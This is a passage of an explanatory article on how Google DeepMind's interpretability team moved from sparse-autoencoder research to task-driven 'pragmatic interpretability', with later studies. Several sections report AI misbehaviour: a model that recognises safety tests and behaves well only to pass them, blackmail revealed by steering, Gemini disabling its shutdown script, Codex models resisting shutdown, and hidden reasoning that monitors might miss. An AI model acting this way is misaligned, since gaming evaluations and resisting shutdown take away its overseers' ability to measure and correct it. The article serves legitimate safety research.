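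Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Gated and JumpReLU. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. This was bad news for a research program that had spent a year improving reconstruction. But the study measured only probing, and Kantamneni and colleagues accepted that even a model's true concepts might help a probe only slightly.

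### The decision, and a dispute about the evidence

In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental SAE research "for the moment". It would still use SAEs, especially to explore puzzling behavior, but would spend less time trying to understand and improve them. It planned instead to study what changes between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they did not call them useless or tell others to stop working on them. They said they might return to this research if someone made progress on the main faults.

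The team also wrote that it would not have cut back its SAE work because of the harmful-intent result alone. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behavior, and most of the successes came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses should not have been so hard to find.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with parts of this but disputed what the probing experiments had tested. Nanda had argued that a complete and crisp set of concepts should have produced better probes, but Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not do so. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, a claim about classifiers rather than SAEs. Nanda answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap meant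 the SAE had failed to find the right concept, whatever the reason. Members of the team disagreed about how much weight the result deserved.

Marks then explained that when a simple baseline does well, the result can count against different things:

- **The task.** If an SAE's success on a task looked impressive and a simple method then matches it, the task was easier than it seemed, and the success says less about SAEs.
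- **SAEs in particular.** Linear probes can also reveal accidental patterns in a dataset. Since that is arguably interpretability too, the finding takes credit from SAEs and gives it to another interpretability method.
- **Interpretability as a whole.** In one exercise, researchers looked for a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, and searching the training data by meaning turned out to work well. Nobody needed the model's internals, so interpretability was less necessary than it had seemed.

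Marks put the harmful-intent result in the last group, because a linear probe that only sorts prompts does not explain anything about the model.

The argument that even a perfect SAE might not help is strong for the probes that used only a few latents, but it doesn't apply to the probe on SAE reconstructions. That probe could use everything in the reconstruction x̂ and still lost 0.048 out of distribution, so at least part of the problem came from the SAE.

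### Later tests

The strongest counterexample came from industry. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a system that finds names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent. Goodfire could not train on real customers' data, so it trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. SAE probes generalized to the real messages much better than ordinary probes did, including ordinary probes that could use several tokens. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, put the SAE probes into use.

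Goodfire suggested several reasons for the difference from earlier results. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger, its SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the model, and the probes labeled individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, and on English alone, ordinary linear probes did better. A smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another. SAE probes can therefore sometimes generalize better than linear probes, but they were not clearly the best tool for this task.

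*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAE latents worked better than a model's raw activations in tests that included detecting toxic text across languages. Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that the ordinary probes in that comparison used only one token.

Later evidence also supported the team's doubts about reconstruction, suggesting that an SAE can get a good reconstruction score while missing most of the concepts it is supposed to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, each standing for a concept, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE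 designs all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, almost all of them common ones.

The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation. It recovered 43% of the concepts, and 99.9% when all the concepts were equally common, so the failure depends partly on the design.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real Gemma 2 2B activations while keeping the latents' directions fixed at random values. In one comparison, the best single latent detected a concept as accurately as in a normal SAE (0.70 for both), perhaps because with 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Training the directions helped on other measures. For example, a normal JumpReLU SAE reproduced 85% of the variation in the activations, against 58% with random directions. The random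 versions came closest to normal SAEs overall when their directions could move part of the way from their starting points, but this allowed them to learn something. Korznikov and colleagues presented the results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### What the team kept

By December 2025 the team thought it had made a significant mistake by relying on reconstruction and sparsity scores. It wrote that it had learned little in the six months after Anthropic's influential SAE paper of October 2023 about whether SAEs would do what it hoped. It thought it would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on objective tasks, which it now called proxy tasks.

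The team still valued SAEs for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. Its main example was a set of latents that show whether a model recognizes the person or thing in a prompt. Steering a model with these latents changed whether it said that it did not know the answer. Many interventions could disrupt such replies, but this connection was a real discovery because the researchers had found the latents without searching for anything related to refusing to answer. The team advised that once researchers know what they are looking for, building a dataset for it usually works better.

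That explains why the team could cut back its SAE research and still release a much larger set of SAEs, *Gemma Scope 2*, on December 19, 2025. The set covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that fundamental SAE research was no longer a priority and offered the release as a tool for other researchers.

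The team also applied some of its earlier lessons in the release. It fine-tuned the SAEs for chat models on the models' own replies, and penalized latents that were active too often. It added transcoders for every layer, because SAEs alone don't show how one representation leads to the next. If researchers hold a model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder latents become linear, which makes circuits much easier to trace.

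## December 2025 onward: Judging interpretability by objective tasks

By the middle of 2025 Nanda no longer expected researchers to explain any large model completely. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had gone "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". Early successes had made a complete explanation seem possible. Researchers had found neurons in image models that detected curves, and Nanda had worked out the algorithm that a small network used for one kind of arithmetic. He still thought researchers had been right to test how far they could take this approach, but it had not worked out well.

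Nanda mainly gave up the hope of guaranteeing that a model is not deceptive. To prove this, researchers would have to understand so much of the model that the unexplained part was too small to contain any deception. He saw no realistic way to reach that level of understanding, and doubted that any other method could provide a guarantee either. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an enormous deal for safety, but now thought it had a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

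Nanda's examples of what partial understanding could do included linear probes, which had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests. A jailbroken model often still represents a request as harmful even though it no longer refuses it, so a probe can detect the harm. Probes also take little enough compute to run every time someone uses a model. However, Nanda warned that attackers had not yet had much chance to evade them.

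The team explained its change of direction in December. Some of the obstacles were familiar from its research: superposition (which could span several layers), persistent SAE errors, and self-repair. Newer obstacles came from AI agents, which may reason at length, call tools and respond to the results over many turns, with some randomness in every token they write. A circuit that explains one next-token prediction explains very little of this behavior.

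Google DeepMind concluded that networks contain some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Interpretability had succeeded with the readable structure but made little progress on the messy rules. This fits the team's experience in 2023, when it found the attention heads that matched answers to letters but could not explain how neurons looked up athletes' sports.

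The team also had a more hopeful reason to change. Problems that safety researchers had once only predicted, such as models behaving differently when they recognize a test, had begun to appear in real systems, so the team could now try methods on them directly.

### Goals, tasks and simple methods

Under the new approach, which the team calls pragmatic interpretability, a project needs a North Star and a proxy task. The North Star is a stepping-stone goal toward making advanced AI safe. The proxy task is something researchers can measure today that tracks progress toward it. To check a proxy task, they ask whether success would really make them think they were closer to the North Star. These are some of the team's examples:

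| North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Find hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a goal into a model and ask researchers who don't know it to find it |
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Suppress this behavior in a current model |
| Control what a model learns when a misleading cue can't be removed from its training data | Put the cue in every training example and stop the model from learning it, without changing the data |
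| Understand what a model learns when trained to reason | Recover as much of its performance as possible from the original model, with minimal help from the trained one |

Proxy tasks can still be misleading. Nanda praised the hidden-goal exercise on 80,000 Hours because a team with an SAE had won it easily. But searching the training data had also worked well in that exercise, and Google DeepMind doubted that this would find a real hidden goal. Similarly, a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

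A proxy task can be a benchmark or, if researchers have a theory about a mechanism, a prediction from that theory that might turn out false. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

The table's last example began in the same way. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, in a student project that the team supervised, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The base model could correct itself reasonably well once someone had written "Wait" for it. Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that it had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. They let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide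 when to backtrack. At those points, a steering vector pushed the base model to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The prediction should also be meaningful outside interpretability. The team considers it weak evidence if an SAE latent affects the model and appears to detect tests, judging by the text that activates it. It would be better evidence if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changed how often the model resorts to blackmail.

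Researchers can still begin with curiosity and choose a proxy task later. In that case, the team advises them to set a time limit (its own target is two weeks) and then look for a task that would confirm what they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the time once, but should otherwise try another approach or project. The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering, and developing new methods only when these fail.

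The team also became more wary of small models, which Nanda had recommended in 2023. It now thought researchers studying GPT-2 small could too easily end up explaining quirks that larger models don't share, and it wanted a stronger reason for such studies.

### Steering a model that recognizes tests

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior and measured a rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

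Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the December announcement, described how it works. Researchers record the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and on another such as "you are talking to a real user". They subtract the second set from the first, which gives a direction that roughly stands for being tested:

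v = activations("you're in a test") − activations("you are talking to a real user")

They then subtract v from the model's activations during the safety tests, which raises the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%.

The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, although a year earlier the DeepMind team would have predicted that they would help with this kind of abstract concept. Steering also suited the problem because the obvious alternative, making tests more realistic, is hard. Models can recognize text written by other models, which rules out most of the easy ways to do it.

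Steering may have caused some of the misbehavior counted in the 8% figure, because the vector might contain concepts related to misbehavior as well as the idea of a test. The DeepMind team raised this possibility and said it didn't think this had happened, but didn't explain why. Lindsey had also found that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. The result therefore depends on which vector researchers choose, and they can't choose by looking for the highest rate of misalignment, because that rate is what they are trying to measure. The experiment shows that the original 0% was unreliable, but it doesn't establish how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

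### A model that disabled its shutdown script

The second case did not use the model's internals. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems to solve in a command-line environment. The model was warned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing the set. The environment also contained the shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

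The team read the model's written reasoning and found a simpler explanation for this than self-preservation. Gemini had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. It couldn't do both, and it sometimes put the math first. If that was the cause, clearer instructions should fix the problem. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time.

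The successful prediction is good evidence that Gemini was not determined to stay running. It is weaker evidence that the cause was only confusion, because a model with a mild preference for finishing its work might also obey a firmer order. The explanation also doesn't cover every model. Palisade, a research group that studies dangerous AI behavior, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the clearer instructions. The DeepMind team could not examine those models, but speculated that a model specialized for coding might treat the shutdown script as another coding puzzle.

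The team used to think that "white-box methods inherently offered more rigor." White-box methods use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. This work led the team to think that either kind could help or mislead, and that rigor came from trying to disprove explanations and combining several sources of evidence. The research on patching had already given reasons to think so. When Zhang and Nanda changed how they corrupted a prompt, they found different attention heads in the same model.

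### What the team still wanted from circuits

The team called ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and said it might yet work. It did not tell others to stop looking for circuits, but it wanted to judge this work by its results on tasks rather than by how closely it approximated a model. The team would welcome a complicated method if it succeeded where simple ones had failed.

The team also recommended one circuit method, attribution graphs, as a standard tool for researchers who already have the trained network it requires. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, had introduced the method. It replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable network trained to imitate them, and then traces the individual steps that lead to the answer on one prompt. Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, but once it is trained,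 producing a graph is easy.

Members of the DeepMind team had helped develop these tools further. In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, with Nanda as a core contributor. Lin (2025) reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that four of the organizations had divided the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder.

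Lin also showed how to test a graph, using the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggested that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital, Austin. Suppressing the "capital" step changed the answer to "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" step produced "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a "California" latent produced "Sacramento". These tests meet the team's standard for checking an explanation because they test predictions about the model's output, but they don't show that the explanation is useful for safety.

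### Objections to the change

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to planning research around its expected impact. He argued in a comment on the Google DeepMind post that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah, who had advised the Chinchilla study, replied that most progress comes from smaller steps and that many people think such steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

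Ngo went on to distinguish engineering, which makes systems safer without explaining them, from science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He thought engineering could help, but that relying on it meant relying on luck. Shah thought methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of this in advance. So they mostly disagree about how far partial understanding can be trusted, and two cases with current models can't settle that.

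The team agreed with Ngo that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, though its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But they thought researchers already did too much of it because they enjoyed it. This was largely an impression, and the team admitted it was hard to tell whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering.

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, defended curiosity for a different reason. In *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), he compared the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600. Glassmakers were producing extremely useful spectacles, but Galileo used the same glass to discover moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because it is the first example of intelligence that people can take apart. When a reader pointed out that Galileo already hoped to answer questions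 about the solar system, Bau agreed and revised the essay. Bau's goal also differs from that of the team, which had written that people who mainly want scientific understanding have less need of a North Star, although they should still test their ideas.

Lindsey shares the team's goals but finds tasks helpful mainly as a final check, and is wary of letting them guide the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two without a clear target, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. This gave them a task, which was to test whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team accepted that choosing a task at the start might have prevented the discovery. But it thought exploring without a task was a reasonable risk for Lindsey's group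 because the group had unusually good judgment and early access to new models, where there is more left to find.

The most direct defense of circuits came from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, in the personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The author compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and a full explanation to using a debugger that exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works also makes it easier to predict when it will fail, which matters if future systems differ greatly from today's.

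The author also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much performance the model loses. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. OpenAI's researchers had made some progress by training models in which most connections are zero. They could explain simple behaviors in these models with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* also reports that making these models larger and sparser improved their abilities while simplifying their circuits.

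These are new models built to be readable, not explanations of existing ones. The DeepMind team saw no sign that such training would become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. A commenter on the essay added that nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. The commenter said that even the weaker goal of giving much more reliable answers than simple methods is hard to reach because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer. The essay responds to the criticism that ambitious research can't be measured, but its measurements show how complete an explanation is, while the DeepMind team wants to know what someone can do with it.

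*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, criticizes that standard. It argues that interpretability takes extra work because researchers have to study a model's internals, and then has to compete with black-box methods that skip this work. Research that improves a safety measurement will survive, according to the essay, but research that teaches people something about the model will disappear if it loses to a simple baseline. The essay's example is a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. Its developers acknowledge that it can describe things the activations don't contain, so it might be useful without providing a reliable explanation.

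The team's rules partly address the essay's worry. Researchers who propose a method must compare it with baselines, but if their contribution is an explanation, a successful prediction can be enough. Venhoff and Arcuschin did not have to show that their way of comparing two models was the best available. But the team also wrote that most of interpretability's useful contributions to safety are methods, because explanations of today's models may not apply to future ones. If other researchers focus on methods for that reason, most of their work will have to beat a baseline, so the worry remains reasonable.

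### Putting the policy into practice in 2026

In June 2026 the team published *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a study that followed much of the team's own advice. It examined a Google model that starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together over up to 48 steps, instead of writing from left to right. Between steps, the model passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that people can't read directly. The researchers wanted to know whether the model could use these vectors for reasoning that a safety monitor would miss.

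They measured this risk by opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. If the vectors are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on. That figure assumes the model takes all 48 steps, but it usually takes 12 to 16, which would make its depth about a third as large. If the vectors are readable, its depth is only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

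Each vector is an average of the model's representations of tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. The team began with a simple method, keeping the information about tokens with a probability above 3% and erasing the differences between all the others. Scores on coding, math and science benchmarks did not fall. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words at the same or a nearby position in the final text. The vectors therefore seem to carry mostly readable guesses about that text.

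Engels and colleagues then tested whether another model could work out facts about DiffusionGemma's behavior from its written output. The other model did about as well as with Gemma 4. But the outputs spanned several blocks of 256 tokens, which DiffusionGemma writes in order like an ordinary model. Hidden reasoning within a single block could be harder to detect.

The study also included exploratory work. When asked to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then explain the answer, DiffusionGemma first favored 9. It changed this to the correct answer, 8, after filling in the explanation further down. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, worked out the next numbers and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text omitted a step in its reasoning.

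Engels and colleagues watched the model's predictions change from step to step and concluded that it needed the temporary 3 to get the later numbers right. A stronger test would be to alter the 3 partway through and see whether the later numbers change, as in activation patching. They listed patching between steps and finding circuits for these behaviors as problems for future research. The simple methods answered the main safety question fairly well, but explaining how the model reasons still requires the kind of experiment that circuit researchers developed.

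Other groups continued to improve those experiments. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, returned to individual neurons, which many researchers had abandoned in favor of SAEs. They used the attribution method from *RelP* to study how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behavior almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller for the same accuracy. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of a whole MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of separate neurons.

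Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is a clear advance on the team's 2023 attempt to understand neurons, and it came partly from taking a simple baseline seriously. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew what steps to look for, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not know.
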